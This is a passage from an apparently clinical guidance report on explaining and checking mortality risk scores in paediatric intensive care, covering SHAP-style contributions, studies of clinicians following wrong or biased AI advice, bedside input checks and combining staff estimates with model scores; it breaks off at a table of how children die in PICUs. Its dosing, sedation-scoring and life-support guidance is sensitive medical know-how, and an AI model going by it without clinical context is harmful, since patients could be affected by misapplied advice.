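A variable's contribution shows how the model calculated its prediction, but it doesn't identify a cause of death. The model gives a low coma score the same 21 points whether it results from a head injury, a seizure or a sedative.

An explanation also doesn't show what to treat, as some of the Pittsburgh staff warned. Ang and colleagues trained five types of model on 36,330 adult intensive care records to predict death within 28 days of leaving the unit. One of the most influential inputs in every model was whether the patient had been in the cardiac surgery recovery unit, which lowered the predicted risk, but moving a patient with septic shock there would not save them. The input probably helps predict survival because many patients in such a unit are recovering from planned operations. PIM3 similarly lowers the predicted risk for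 children recovering from heart surgery.

A contribution also doesn't show that the prediction is right. If the laboratory mixed up two blood samples, lactate still gets its 17 points, and the contributions still sum correctly. Ang and colleagues found it reassuring that their models relied on largely the same inputs, but this is weak reassurance because models trained on the same records can all learn the same mistake.

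### Correlated inputs and the reference group

Suppose systolic and mean blood pressure carry the same information, so either one raises the predicted risk from 2% to 12% and adding the other changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders in which they can be added gives each 5 percentage points. A lactate result worth 6 points would then appear at the top of the chart, even though blood pressure as a whole raised the prediction by 10. Adding up the bars for related inputs would show the full 10 points, which is a better reason than tidiness for the grouping that Pittsburgh staff wanted.

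Correlation causes a harder problem in the calculation. Most models need a value for every input, so the software can't leave one out. Instead, it substitutes values from children in the reference group and averages the resulting predictions. There are two common ways to choose those values.

One option is to draw the substitute values without regard to the child's other readings. The software may then combine one child's systolic pressure of 60 with another's mean pressure of 90. No real patient has a mean pressure above the systolic, so the model learned nothing about such patients, but the average still includes its output for this combination.

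The other method is to draw only values that fit the child's known readings. This avoids impossible combinations of readings, but it can attribute part of the prediction to an input that the model never uses. If a model uses only systolic pressure, knowing the mean pressure still narrows down what the systolic is likely to be, so the chart shows a bar for the mean too. The first method usually suits clinicians looking for a faulty reading better, because a reading the model doesn't use cannot have caused an error in its prediction. A unit should ask the vendor which method the software uses.

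The reference group matters as much as the method. When the first method is applied to PIM3 on the log-odds scale, an input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the child's value and the group's average. Ventilation in the first hour has a weight of 0.9763. If 40% of the reference group were ventilated, a ventilated child gets a contribution of 0.59, which multiplies the odds of death by 1.8. If 90% were ventilated, the same formula gives the same child a contribution of 0.10, which multiplies the odds by only 1.1.

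A poorly chosen reference group can reverse the message. Suppose a child's predicted risk is 12%. The contributions sum to +8.2 points against a group whose average is 3.8% (the mortality in British and Irish units), but to −3.3 points against one whose average is 15.3% (the mortality at Severance Hospital). The second chart would make the child look fairly safe, although the predicted risk is about three times the British and Irish average. The reference average should therefore equal the baseline risk shown on the screen. If the unit has recalibrated the model, the software also has to explain the recalibrated output, or the bars won't add up to the percentage above them.

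### Past patients, raw data, published evidence and uncertainty

A display could instead show what happened to similar children. Clinicians can read this without knowing statistics, but a handful of past cases gives an imprecise estimate of risk. If the true risk is 40% and the screen shows ten comparable children, there is a one in six chance that two or fewer of them died. The software also has to define "similar" from recorded data, so it may match two children whom a nurse would see as clearly different.

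Clinicians have been unenthusiastic about this kind of explanation. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, showed 19 intensive care physicians four explanations for advice on drug doses. On a scale from 0 to 4, the physicians rated explanations in general at 3.2, but rated the explanation that showed the training cases with the most influence on the advice at only 1.4. The Toronto clinicians interviewed in 2019 had similar doubts.

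Explanations that show the raw data are easier for clinicians to check. VBridge, a tool designed with paediatric cardiac surgery data, links the inputs behind a prediction to the child's original records. The final Pittsburgh screen works on the same principle.

Published evidence is less useful for checking a mortality score than a treatment recommendation, because a trial can't confirm that one child's risk of death is 40%. Clinicians may also fail to weigh good evidence shown beside a prediction. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024), 32 physicians were given 12 invented cases of myeloma, a blood cancer, with results from a simulated trial and predictions from a simulated model. When the trial results and the model's predictions favoured different treatments, most physicians moved towards the model's choice, often before reading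 anything about how the model was trained or validated. After reading those details, they rated the model as more reliable, but most could not describe the validation they had just read about.

An uncertainty interval shows how precise a risk estimate is. A 40% risk might be based on 20 similar children, eight of whom died, or on 2,000, of whom 800 died. The 95% interval is 22% to 61% in the first case and 38% to 42% in the second. (Real models compute intervals in other ways, but the principle is the same.) Even with the narrow interval, clinicians can't tell whether this child will die, and the estimate could still be wrong because of a mislabelled blood sample.

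In *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2021) showed five cardiac critical care clinicians at a children's hospital three sketches of the uncertainty in a model's predictions of cardiac arrest within ten minutes. All five first preferred a plain line with an error band. A version that faded as uncertainty rose made them distrust the prediction, because it reminded them of a faulty monitor. They cared more about the source of the uncertainty, such as a lead that had fallen off or a child who had just arrived, than about the width of the band. They also said that a rising risk would make them reassess the child however uncertain the score was.

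*Beyond Predictions* (2025), a newer experiment, suggests that information about an AI's confidence can improve decisions. Participants who worked without AI classified 78.0% of the items correctly. Those who saw the AI's decision scored 79.0% (not a significant gain), and those who also saw an explanation of its confidence scored 82.5%, probably because they learned which answers to doubt. But a mortality score is already a probability, so adding "40% confidence" to a 40% risk would only repeat the prediction. It would be more useful to show the interval around the score and explain the reason for it.

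Software can also withhold a prediction, for example when a key input is missing, a reading is physically impossible, or the child is unlike any in the training data. PIM3 instead treats a missing value as normal. If the software gives a reason for withholding a prediction, such as "no lactate in the last 12 hours", a nurse can act on it, but if it shows only a blank space, staff may take that as reassurance. The software is also likely to withhold predictions most often for children with rare conditions.

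### Experiments in which clinicians saw explanations

Clinicians often like feature explanations. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), cardiovascular professionals praised SHAP charts as quick to read, although one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Clinicians may like the charts without getting better at rejecting wrong predictions, and an experiment can measure whether the charts help with this only if some of its predictions are wrong.

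Several experiments have included none. Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists' Trust*, asked 47 critical care physicians at five Israeli hospitals to judge three cases with a simulated system that predicted bacteraemia, an infection of the bloodstream. Each physician used one of three screens. The first listed the values of the algorithm's ten most influential inputs. The second instead showed the measurements clinicians normally use, with their normal ranges. The third also showed the usual measurements, but physicians had to type them in first. The rate of agreement with the prediction did not differ between the screens, but physicians who saw the algorithm's inputs reported less trust in the system in a questionnaire afterwards.

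That finding conflicts with the expectation that transparency builds trust. It doesn't prove that seeing the algorithm's inputs caused the distrust, because the physicians who saw them also lost the table they were used to. Since every prediction was correct, the lower trust was, if anything, misplaced. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, from the same year, reports a benefit from explanations, but it too used only correct advice, so an explanation that persuaded people to accept everything would also have done well.

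*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the largest of these experiments on wrong advice. It randomly assigned 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states to see AI predictions with or without explanations. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused an adult's breathing failure. They worked through two cases without AI, then three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one.

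| AI support | Change from the 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have done nothing or undone more than half the harm, but they almost certainly did not undo all of it. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations openly pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These were explanations of X-ray images, so the result may not carry over exactly to a table of laboratory values.

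The closest evidence from intensive care concerns drug doses. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, had 86 intensive care doctors prescribe fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for adults with sepsis. Each doctor worked through 16 cases, some with no advice, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with an AI recommendation, and some with the recommendation and a feature explanation. The recommendation moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour on its own and 85 ml an hour with an explanation. Doctors took about 80 seconds per case in every condition, although reading the explanations closely might have slowed them down. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice.

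There is no agreed correct dose in sepsis, so that experiment could show that advice influenced decisions but not that it made them wrong. Its successor, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), included plainly dangerous advice. It put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a researcher playing a nurse, and a screen of AI advice with four kinds of explanation. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Counting requests for a senior opinion, they stopped or escalated 92% of the unsafe ones.

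These numbers are encouraging, but the explanations probably contributed little to them. Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the physicians. They fixated on the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, and almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small sample. Every physician saw explanations, so the study cannot show how many unsafe doses they would have stopped without them. The unsafe doses were also extreme, and an experienced doctor can recognise an extreme dose without knowing how the computer arrived at it.

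Reviews from 2026 find the same mixed results across medicine. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when explanations were added, but the further gain from explanations was not significant. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that explanations often, but not always, increased clinicians' trust in good systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, and that clinicians often could not tell correct advice from incorrect. By contrast, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect advice and found that explanations improved clinicians' overall handling of both.

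### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write its reasons in sentences, which is closer to how a colleague would explain a concern. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested such explanations with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and scans. One group worked without a model, and the others saw output from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three formats.

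| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with reasons | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but the last column doesn't support this, since radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as without it. Part of the gain may come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its steps. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the step-by-step format, but another, restricted to patients for whom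 all three formats were equally right or wrong, found no significant benefit.

Radiologists who saw the ranked list mostly went along with a wrong first choice, even though the format looks like a safeguard because doctors routinely consider several possible diagnoses. GPT-4 made its errors on different patients in each format, so the 80% and 30% figures are not strictly comparable.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the participants who saw only a prediction made more accurate decisions than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with both persuasive versions. A PICU that uses a language model to turn SHAP values into a paragraph should therefore keep the wording neutral and show the raw readings beside it. Fluent prose can also add a causal claim that is not in the model's output, such as "the risk is high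 because the kidneys are failing".

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new experiments appear, seems more favourable to explanations. It found that AI assistance improved people's performance more when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But this result comes from comparing different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways. Better performance also doesn't show that people caught the model's errors, because they can improve by accepting everything a more accurate model tells them. In *AutoAnalysis*, the strongest predictor of benefit was whether the AI alone outperformed the humans alone.

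### The argument from verifiability

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simple account of why the results vary so much. If a person can't tell which of an AI's answers are right, they can only accept them all or ignore them all, and neither policy can outperform the better of the two working alone. An explanation helps when it makes checking an answer take much less effort than finding it.

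Fok and Weld give the example of a maze. Deciding whether a route exists takes a long search, but if the AI draws one, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. The person can accept the correct routes and search only when the AI's route fails. This can improve accuracy even when the AI is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine someone who is right 80% of the time, helped by an AI that is right 10% of the time. If the person can always recognise the AI's correct answers, their joint accuracy is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82%.

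A feature explanation doesn't provide this kind of check. It describes how the model reached its answer, but a model can reach a wrong answer for plausible reasons. It can also reach a correct answer for bad reasons, and a clinician who notices a bad reason may then reject the correct answer. Whether or not the answer was correct, the explanation leaves that clinician to work out the patient's risk from the beginning.

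Fok and Weld compare 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, without an explanation. One of the 21 results that showed no gain concerned sepsis treatment.

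The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were published, and there were only five successes, mostly in question-answering tasks. The later medical evidence mostly fits. The physicians in the simulated ward could compare a dose with what they knew to be safe, and they caught most of the bad ones. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had no comparably quick way to check a diagnosis, and a visible flaw in the AI's reasoning did not stop them from being misled.

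A later analysis, *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), suggests that the argument is too strict if it treats checking as the only benefit of an explanation. It re-examined two experiments by calculating how much useful information an explanation could add to what participants already knew. Explanations improved decisions about whether a text was deceptive, but did little for judging whether a text was positive or negative, where they contained almost nothing that readers had not already noticed. An explanation might therefore help a PICU doctor by pointing to a creatinine result that nobody had looked at, even if it can't confirm the predicted risk. A list of recent changes might do this just as well, and no study described here has compared the two in a PICU.

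### Why nobody can check a 40% risk at the time

A clinician can't check a predicted risk of death the way one can check a path through a maze, because the outcome hasn't happened yet when the score appears. The patient's eventual outcome doesn't show whether the prediction was right either, since a 40% risk is compatible with both death and survival. Fok and Weld accept that checking has limited value when chance partly decides the outcome.

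Doctors can draw the wrong conclusion about a model by learning from individual outcomes. Suppose the model predicts a 40% risk of death for each of 100 children, a doctor estimates 20% for each, and 40 die. The model was perfectly calibrated, but the doctor's estimate was closer to the outcome for each of the 60 children who survived. A doctor who kept count case by case would conclude that the model usually overestimated the risk.

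Fok and Weld distinguish two ways to judge whether someone relied on an AI appropriately. Following its advice was right by outcome if the advice proved correct, and right by strategy if the AI could be expected to do better than the person, given what was known then. Only the second standard makes sense for a mortality score. An explanation of a single prediction cannot show whether the score can be expected to do better than a clinician. The evidence for that comes from groups of children, through the replay and the clinicians' first estimates in the silent trial.

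Clinicians can verify the inputs to a prediction, such as whether the lactate result belongs to this child, whether the coma score was recorded before the sedative was given, and whether a pressure of 250 came from a blocked line. A false input is a good reason to set the prediction aside, though the child may still be in danger for other reasons. The prediction can also be wrong when all its inputs are correct.

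Checking inputs could help, but only modestly. The example unit that scored each child once had 118 flags a year, 20 of them for children who died. Even on the generous assumption that 20 of the 98 false flags rested on bad data, and that the explanation helped staff find every one without dismissing a true flag, the positive predictive value would rise only from 17% to 20%. The remaining 78 false flags would be for children whose data were correct and who survived, many of them after being in real danger, so no display could have exposed those flags as errors.

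A unit can test whether its own explanation display helps clinicians catch errors by planting errors in replayed cases, such as another child's blood result, and randomly assigning clinicians to see the score with raw data alone or with the explanation added. It then compares the share of planted errors each group finds and the share of sound predictions each group wrongly rejects. If clinicians find 40% of planted errors without the explanation and 60% with it, the test needs about 97 judgements of planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It needs more if each clinician judges several cases, because one person's answers tend to be alike.

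A third group could see a false explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a 2026 study, used this method in ten cases, shuffling the contributions so that they no longer matched their inputs, without telling the clinicians. If PICU staff found a shuffled chart as convincing as the real one, the real chart would be adding confidence without helping them check the prediction, and the unit should remove it.

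## Checking a score at the bedside when time is short

A clinician can mainly verify whether a score's inputs are right, and may have only four or five minutes to do so on a busy shift. The check starts only after someone has looked at the child, and if the child is visibly deteriorating, treatment comes first.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down your own estimate of the risk before opening the score | 30 seconds | Evidence that staff estimates add information; reasoning for doing it first |
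| 2. Compare the score with the unit's baseline risk and the child's earlier scores | 30 seconds | Reasoning |
| 3. Look for wrong or stale values among the leading inputs | 1 minute | Evidence that some inputs are unreliable; reasoning that this check finds them |
| 4. Ask whether a treatment explains the leading input | 1 minute | Evidence for coma scores under sedation; reasoning for other inputs |
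| 5. Ask what the model cannot see | 30 seconds | Some evidence, from a hospital deterioration score |
| 6. Decide what the score changes, and record it | 30 seconds | Reasoning |

The times are working guesses, and the sequence as a whole is untested.

Step 1 comes first because a doctor who has already seen 40% can't tell what they would have thought without it. In step 2, the shape of the trend suggests where to look. A sudden jump between two updates often comes from one new value, which may be an error or a real event. A slow climb over a day is harder to explain as an error, because several values would usually have to be wrong in the same direction.

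In step 3, the clinician checks the two or three inputs that contribute most to the score. For each, they check that the value belongs to this child, that it is physically possible, and how old the measurement is. Some models carry the last result forward, so a lactate from yesterday evening can look current.

Coma scores need particular care. They add up marks for eye opening, speech and movement, and range from 3 (no response) to 15. In *Inter-Rater Reliability between Critical Care Nurses Performing a Pediatric Modification*, Kirschen, Snyder and colleagues had pairs of trained PICU nurses score the same children. The nurses agreed on the movement mark 79% of the time overall, but only 55% to 59% of the time for children with developmental disabilities. A one-point change at shift handover may therefore reflect only the change of nurse.

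Step 5 matters because staff notice things that never reach the model. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* describes a model trained on the messages that hospital teams send each other. Alone, it performed only modestly compared with a commercial score computed from the record, but the two together performed better than either. Records often omit signs such as agitation, difficulty speaking and a poor response to treatment. In a PICU, they often also omit a parent's remark that the child seems different.

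A clinician can stop checking the score early if no plausible result would change the next few hours of care. If the team is already doing everything it would do for a child with a 40% risk of death, it can wait until the ward round to find out whether the risk is really 8%.

### A sedated child with a score of 40%

The case worked through in the previous section shows what step 4 can catch. A child on a ventilator is receiving continuous infusions of a sedative and a paralysing drug. The score is 40%, against a baseline of 2%. The explanation attributes 21 of the extra 38 percentage points to a coma score of 3 and the other 17 to lactate. Before opening the score, the doctor had written down an estimate of 10%.

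When a child is sedated, paralysed or anaesthetised, a coma score of 3 shows only that the drugs are working. Such scores are common in records. *Interpreting traumatic brain injury severity* (2025) reports that patients who reached the emergency department already sedated or on a breathing tube typically had the lowest mark for all three responses, which gives a total of 3. Under the PRISM III rules, as given in Medical Algorithms' *PRISM III score*, staff should not score mental status within two hours of sedation, paralysis or anaesthesia. If the drugs are continuous, staff should use the child's mental status from before they were started. Southern Health's *Neurological Assessment Record* includes the code "NT" (non-testable), which at least keeps a false 3 out of the record.

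Subtracting the coma score's 21 percentage points from the predicted risk would suggest 19%, but the model gives 8% when the coma score is left out. The 8% figure averages over other children's coma scores and contains no information about this child's brain, so it isn't quite the right estimate either.

The right check is to rerun the model with a valid coma score. Suppose the chart shows a score of 14 shortly before the sedative was started, and the rerun gives a mortality risk of 7%. If the chart had shown 6, after a long seizure at home, the rerun might have given 33%, even though the original screen would have been identical.

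A child who arrived already sedated may have no valid coma score. The doctor can then run the model at both ends of the scale and report the range, here 6% with a score of 15 and 40% with a score of 3. The range is a reminder that the risk depends on a brain examination nobody has been able to do. Staff have to rely on other findings instead, such as the reaction of the pupils, a brain scan or a recording of the brain's electrical activity. *Serial Neurologic Assessment in Pediatrics* (Budzynski, DeLeo and colleagues) describes a bedside tool for detecting neurological change in children who are sedated or on a breathing tube, but staff can't enter its result as a coma score.

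The rerun may also be inaccurate. If the hospitals that supplied the training data also recorded sedated children as 3, the model's estimate for a score of 3 is based on a mixture of sedated and truly comatose children, and its estimate for 14 is based mostly on children who were awake. Children who need sedation and a ventilator are usually sicker than those who are awake, so the 7% could be too low. A unit should ask the developer how hospitals scored sedated children in the training data, and test reruns on its own sedated patients before staff rely on them.

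The rest of the prediction is still useful despite the faulty coma score. Lactate is still raised, and a 7% risk is more than three times the baseline. The sensible response is to repeat the lactate, look for its cause, and record that the 40% prediction relied on an invalid coma score.

### How well PICU staff predict death unaided

The doctor's own estimate of 10% deserves some weight. *Combining physician's subjective and physiology-based objective mortality risk predictions* (Marcin, 2000) covers 642 consecutive admissions to one PICU. For each child, the senior doctor (attending), the doctor training in intensive care (fellow), the more junior trainee (resident) and the nurse responsible estimated the risk of death as a percentage and said how certain they were.

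| Who or what predicted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attendings | 0.953 |
| Nurses | 0.935 |
| PRISM III | 0.924 |
| Residents | 0.923 |
| Fellows | 0.870 |

No staff group differed significantly from PRISM III. With only 36 deaths, each figure has a margin of roughly 0.05 to 0.08 either way, so the order of the rows could easily change in another unit.

The groups differed much more in calibration. Of these children, 5.6% died. Attendings' estimates averaged 6.1%, fellows' 7.9%, residents' 10.0% and nurses' 16.3%. The nurses ranked the children well but overstated the risk nearly threefold. A unit can correct a consistent overestimate as it would recalibrate a model. It would be a mistake to discount a nurse's view of which child is sickest because the percentage is too high.

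Clinicians' confidence is a weaker guide. *Certainty and mortality prediction in critically ill children*, which covers the same admissions, found that attendings and fellows were least sure of their mortality predictions between 5% and 95%. A second estimate from a model would be most useful for these children.

Staff do much worse when the question is harder. In *Clinician Accuracy in Identifying and Predicting Organ Dysfunction in Critically Ill Children*, Carlton, Close and colleagues asked PICU doctors and nurse practitioners in Michigan which children would develop new or worsening failure of several organs. This happened in 8.2% of 476 admissions, so always predicting "no" would have been right about 92% of the time. The clinicians' predictions were 82.6% accurate, and when they predicted new or worsening failure, they were right in 22% of cases.

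Staff predictions of death may also seem accurate partly because they are self-fulfilling. In adult units, *Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality* (Rocker, Cook and colleagues, 2004) found that limits on life support tended to follow when physicians put the chance of survival below 10%.

The evidence on accuracy in children is old. *Real-Time Assessment of Factors Impacting Prognostic Predictions After Pediatric Cardiac Arrest* (McSherry and Zhang, 2026) is newer and collected 548 questionnaires from staff in Philadelphia. It reports which facts they used but leaves the effect on accuracy to later work.

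### Putting the two estimates together

Marcin combined each staff estimate, weighted by its certainty, with PRISM III. The combination had a higher AUROC than either source alone and was better calibrated. The improvement over the staff estimates was uncertain, with p-values as high as 0.09.

*Predicting the Risk of Mortality in Children using a Fuzzy-Probabilistic Hybrid Model* (Rey, Mayordomo-Colunga and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar study of 599 children in Oviedo, Spain, and Riga, Latvia. Within 20 hours of admission, doctors and nurses marked a likely range for each child's risk of death, and the researchers averaged the midpoints of these ranges. They then set each method to catch about 70% of deaths and compared how many survivors each correctly identified.

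| Method | Both units | Oviedo | Riga |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIM2 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 78.4% |
| Staff estimate | 92.6% | 91.8% | 93.1% |
| Both together | 96.4% | 97.0% | 92.5% |

In a unit with 975 survivors a year, the pooled figures would mean about 134 false flags from PIM2, 72 from the staff and 35 from the two combined. That would be a large reduction, but the figures are based on only 24 deaths, and in Riga adding PIM2 to the staff estimate brought no improvement. The comparison also favours the staff, who could watch a child for up to 20 hours, whereas PIM2 uses readings from around admission. The staff also overestimated the risk of death, giving an average of 9.8% when 4.0% of the children died.

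Adults show the same pattern. In the older study *Assessing and combining repeated prognosis of physicians and temporal models*, physicians' predictions had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.79 on different days, and models built only on objective data had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74. Combining the two gave 0.80 to 0.83.

A unit that wants to combine the estimates formally can fit a small regression to its own outcomes:

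$$L = a + b\,L_{\text{clinician}} + c\,L_{\text{model}}$$

As in recalibration, each $L$ is a log-odds and $a$ moves all the results up or down. The weights $b$ and $c$ set how much each source counts. With $a = 0$ and both weights at one half, a clinician's 5% and a model's 20% combine to about 10%. The formula requires an estimate made before the clinician sees the score, because otherwise the score counts twice. Fitting the formula also requires several years of data on deaths.

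Until a unit has those data, it is better to keep the two numbers separate and treat a wide gap as a reason to look again. For the sedated child, the gap between 10% and 40% would have prompted the doctor to check the coma score even without an explanation on the screen.

None of these studies tested whether children did better when staff had both estimates.

### Which patients the models get wrong

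Most wrong predictions come from good data, so checking the inputs does not catch them. Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues (2023) show this in *Comparison of correctly and incorrectly classified patients for in-hospital mortality prediction*, using data from about 58,000 American adults who had spent at least a day in intensive care. They trained three types of algorithm 100 times each on different random samples of the patients, and added the predictions of an established adult score. They counted a patient's classification as consistent if more than 90% of all these predictions agreed.

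| Predictions for the patient | Survived | Died | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently "will survive" | 34,056 | 546 | 1.6% |
| Inconsistent | 11,779 | 1,329 | 10.1% |
| Consistently "will die" | about 6,550 | 3,984 | 38% |

The survivors who were predicted to die looked much like the patients who died. About 60% of these survivors were on a ventilator, compared with 69% of the correctly predicted deaths and 12% of the correctly predicted survivors. The patients who died unexpectedly had looked fairly well on their first day, and only 17% of them were ventilated. No single input separated the wrong predictions from the right ones.

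A clinician who investigates a false alarm will usually find a sick patient with correct data. Stenwig and colleagues used a cut-off that balanced missed deaths against false alarms. A stricter cut-off would have flagged fewer survivors.

Normal-looking inputs are no reason to drop a nurse's concern about a child with a low score, because patients who die unexpectedly tend to have such inputs.

More than a fifth of the patients were in the inconsistent group, whose predictions depended on which version of the model was running. These patients died at about the average rate for the whole database, so staff would have learned almost nothing from a flag on one of them. Software could run several versions of a model and show when they disagree, without taking any of the clinician's time. Requiring all the predictions to agree, instead of half, more than halved the false alarms and lost few of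 the correctly predicted deaths. Raising the cut-off might work nearly as well, though, because versions tend to disagree about patients close to it.

These patients are adults, and age was the models' most important input, so the percentages won't apply to children. False alarms in children will probably still resemble true ones, though, because a model can only flag patients whose data look dangerous.

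### Following a wrong score and ignoring a right one

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output even when the output is wrong. The opposite error, under-use, is ignoring an output that deserved attention. Either could harm the sedated child. If the team believes the 40% prediction, they may rush a ventilated child through the hospital for a brain scan. If they instead spot the false coma score and dismiss the whole prediction, they may miss the rising lactate.

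A unit can look for both failures in its records, provided the software stores the clinician's first estimate, the score, and the estimate afterwards.

| Failure | What the records would contain | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Following a score that is wrongly high | A low first estimate, a later one close to the score, an urgent test or call, then a corrected input | A cautious team that would have acted anyway |
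| Following a score that is wrongly low | A worried note or high first estimate, then a cancelled review or longer gaps between observations, then deterioration | A child whose condition changed after the score |
| Ignoring a score that is rightly high | A flag with no response, then treatment hours later for a problem already visible in the inputs | A team already treating the problem that wrote nothing down |

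The stored estimates also show how far staff move toward the score. If a doctor first writes 10%, sees a score of 40% and settles on 25%, the estimate has moved half of the way to the score. The analyst can average this share separately for scores later found to rest on bad data and for sound scores. If the two averages are about the same, staff aren't telling good scores from bad. There is reason to expect some of this, since a deliberately biased model cut clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11 points in earlier experiments.

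An audit that starts from deaths will exaggerate how much staff under-use the model. The example unit has 118 flags a year, 20 of them for children who died. If staff ignored half the flags at random, a review of the deaths would find ten ignored warnings, which would look like negligence. A review of all 59 ignored flags would find that 49 of the children survived. The unit needs both counts to judge whether staff were unreasonable.

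Alert fatigue is partly a sensible response to frequent false flags. If 17% of flags are true, meaning the child dies, a doctor who answers ten has about a one in six chance of seeing no true flags. Repeated scoring raises that chance. Early signs of fatigue are that staff take longer to open flags and close more of them without comment, while the share of true flags stays the same. A unit can reduce the burden by letting staff record the cause of a flag, so that they need to check only what has changed when the same child is flagged again.

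### Seniority, night shifts and disagreement

Studies disagree about whether senior staff predict better. Attendings had the best-calibrated estimates in Marcin's unit, but Carlton and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between grades. *Physicians' ability to predict hospital mortality in acutely deteriorating patients* (Ramos, Dias and Forte, 2018) also found no difference, in 2,374 referrals of adults to intensive care in Brazil. By contrast, *Accuracy of physician and nurse predictions for 28-day prognosis in ICU* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that physicians in an adult unit were right 90.1% of the time and nurses 64.4%. Staff in that study predicted only whether the patient would be alive or dead on day 28, and people who overestimate risk do badly on such a question even if they rank patients well.

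The senior doctor decides what to do, but a junior doctor's estimate shouldn't be ignored because of rank. The simplest way to prevent this is for everyone to write down their estimate of the child's risk of death before anyone speaks.

Studies in children provide little evidence about estimates made at night. Rey and colleagues collected estimates after the morning and afternoon rounds, and the estimates in *Certainty and mortality prediction in critically ill children* also came from rounds. At 3 a.m. the doctor may be meeting the child for the first time, and routine blood results may be many hours old. An estimate made then probably deserves less weight, and the trend probably deserves more. The day team can help by including its own estimate and the main reason for it in the handover.

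When colleagues disagree, they may be looking at different facts. McSherry and Zhang found that the factors staff used to predict recovery after cardiac arrest varied by discipline, and that reliance on brain imaging and monitoring grew over the first week. Colleagues can also disagree when the facts are the same. An appendix from National Academies Press describes a survey in which children's cancer specialists and intensive care doctors read identical cases and gave widely different prognoses.

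If two estimates differ by a factor of three or more, each person should name the fact that most influenced theirs, and someone should check those facts. If the gap remains, the team can act on the higher estimate for anything harmless and quick, such as another examination or a repeat blood test. The score is one more estimate and shouldn't settle the disagreement alone, particularly when it is based on the same results as one person's estimate.

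### When there is no time to finish

An emergency in the next bed can interrupt the check at any step. What to do then depends on the direction of the score:

- **A high score** still justifies examining the child soon. It doesn't justify a risky test or treatment that the child's condition wouldn't justify by itself.
- **A low score** counts as no information. The child keeps the same monitoring, and nobody cancels a review because of it.
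- **A score with a known fault that nobody has rerun** is void. Staff should not repair it by subtraction or pass on the original percentage.

Whoever leaves a check unfinished records what remains to be done, who will do it and by when. For the sedated child, the note might read: "Score of 40% invalid because coma score taken under sedation. Lactate confirmed at 01:30, repeat due 03:30. Night registrar to rerun score by 04:00." A colleague who saw only "40%" would have to restart the check, or might trust the invalid score.

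If the software can't rerun a prediction, the unit should decide in advance what staff will do when a leading input is invalid. The safest rule is to fall back on the clinical examination and the staff's own estimates, which ranked children about as well as the static scores did in the studies above. Staff should never treat an unfinished check as grounds for an irreversible step.

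## Using a score in decisions about life support and in talks with parents

Withdrawing a ventilator from a child who needs it is irreversible. A score can mislead the people making that decision even when all its inputs are correct, because many of the deaths in the data used to build the model followed decisions to withdraw ventilators from earlier patients.

### How children die in intensive care

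Mand and colleagues sorted the 219 deaths in German PICUs by what happened at the end:

| Mode of death | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal: doctors stopped life-sustaining treatment already under way | 66 | 30.1% |
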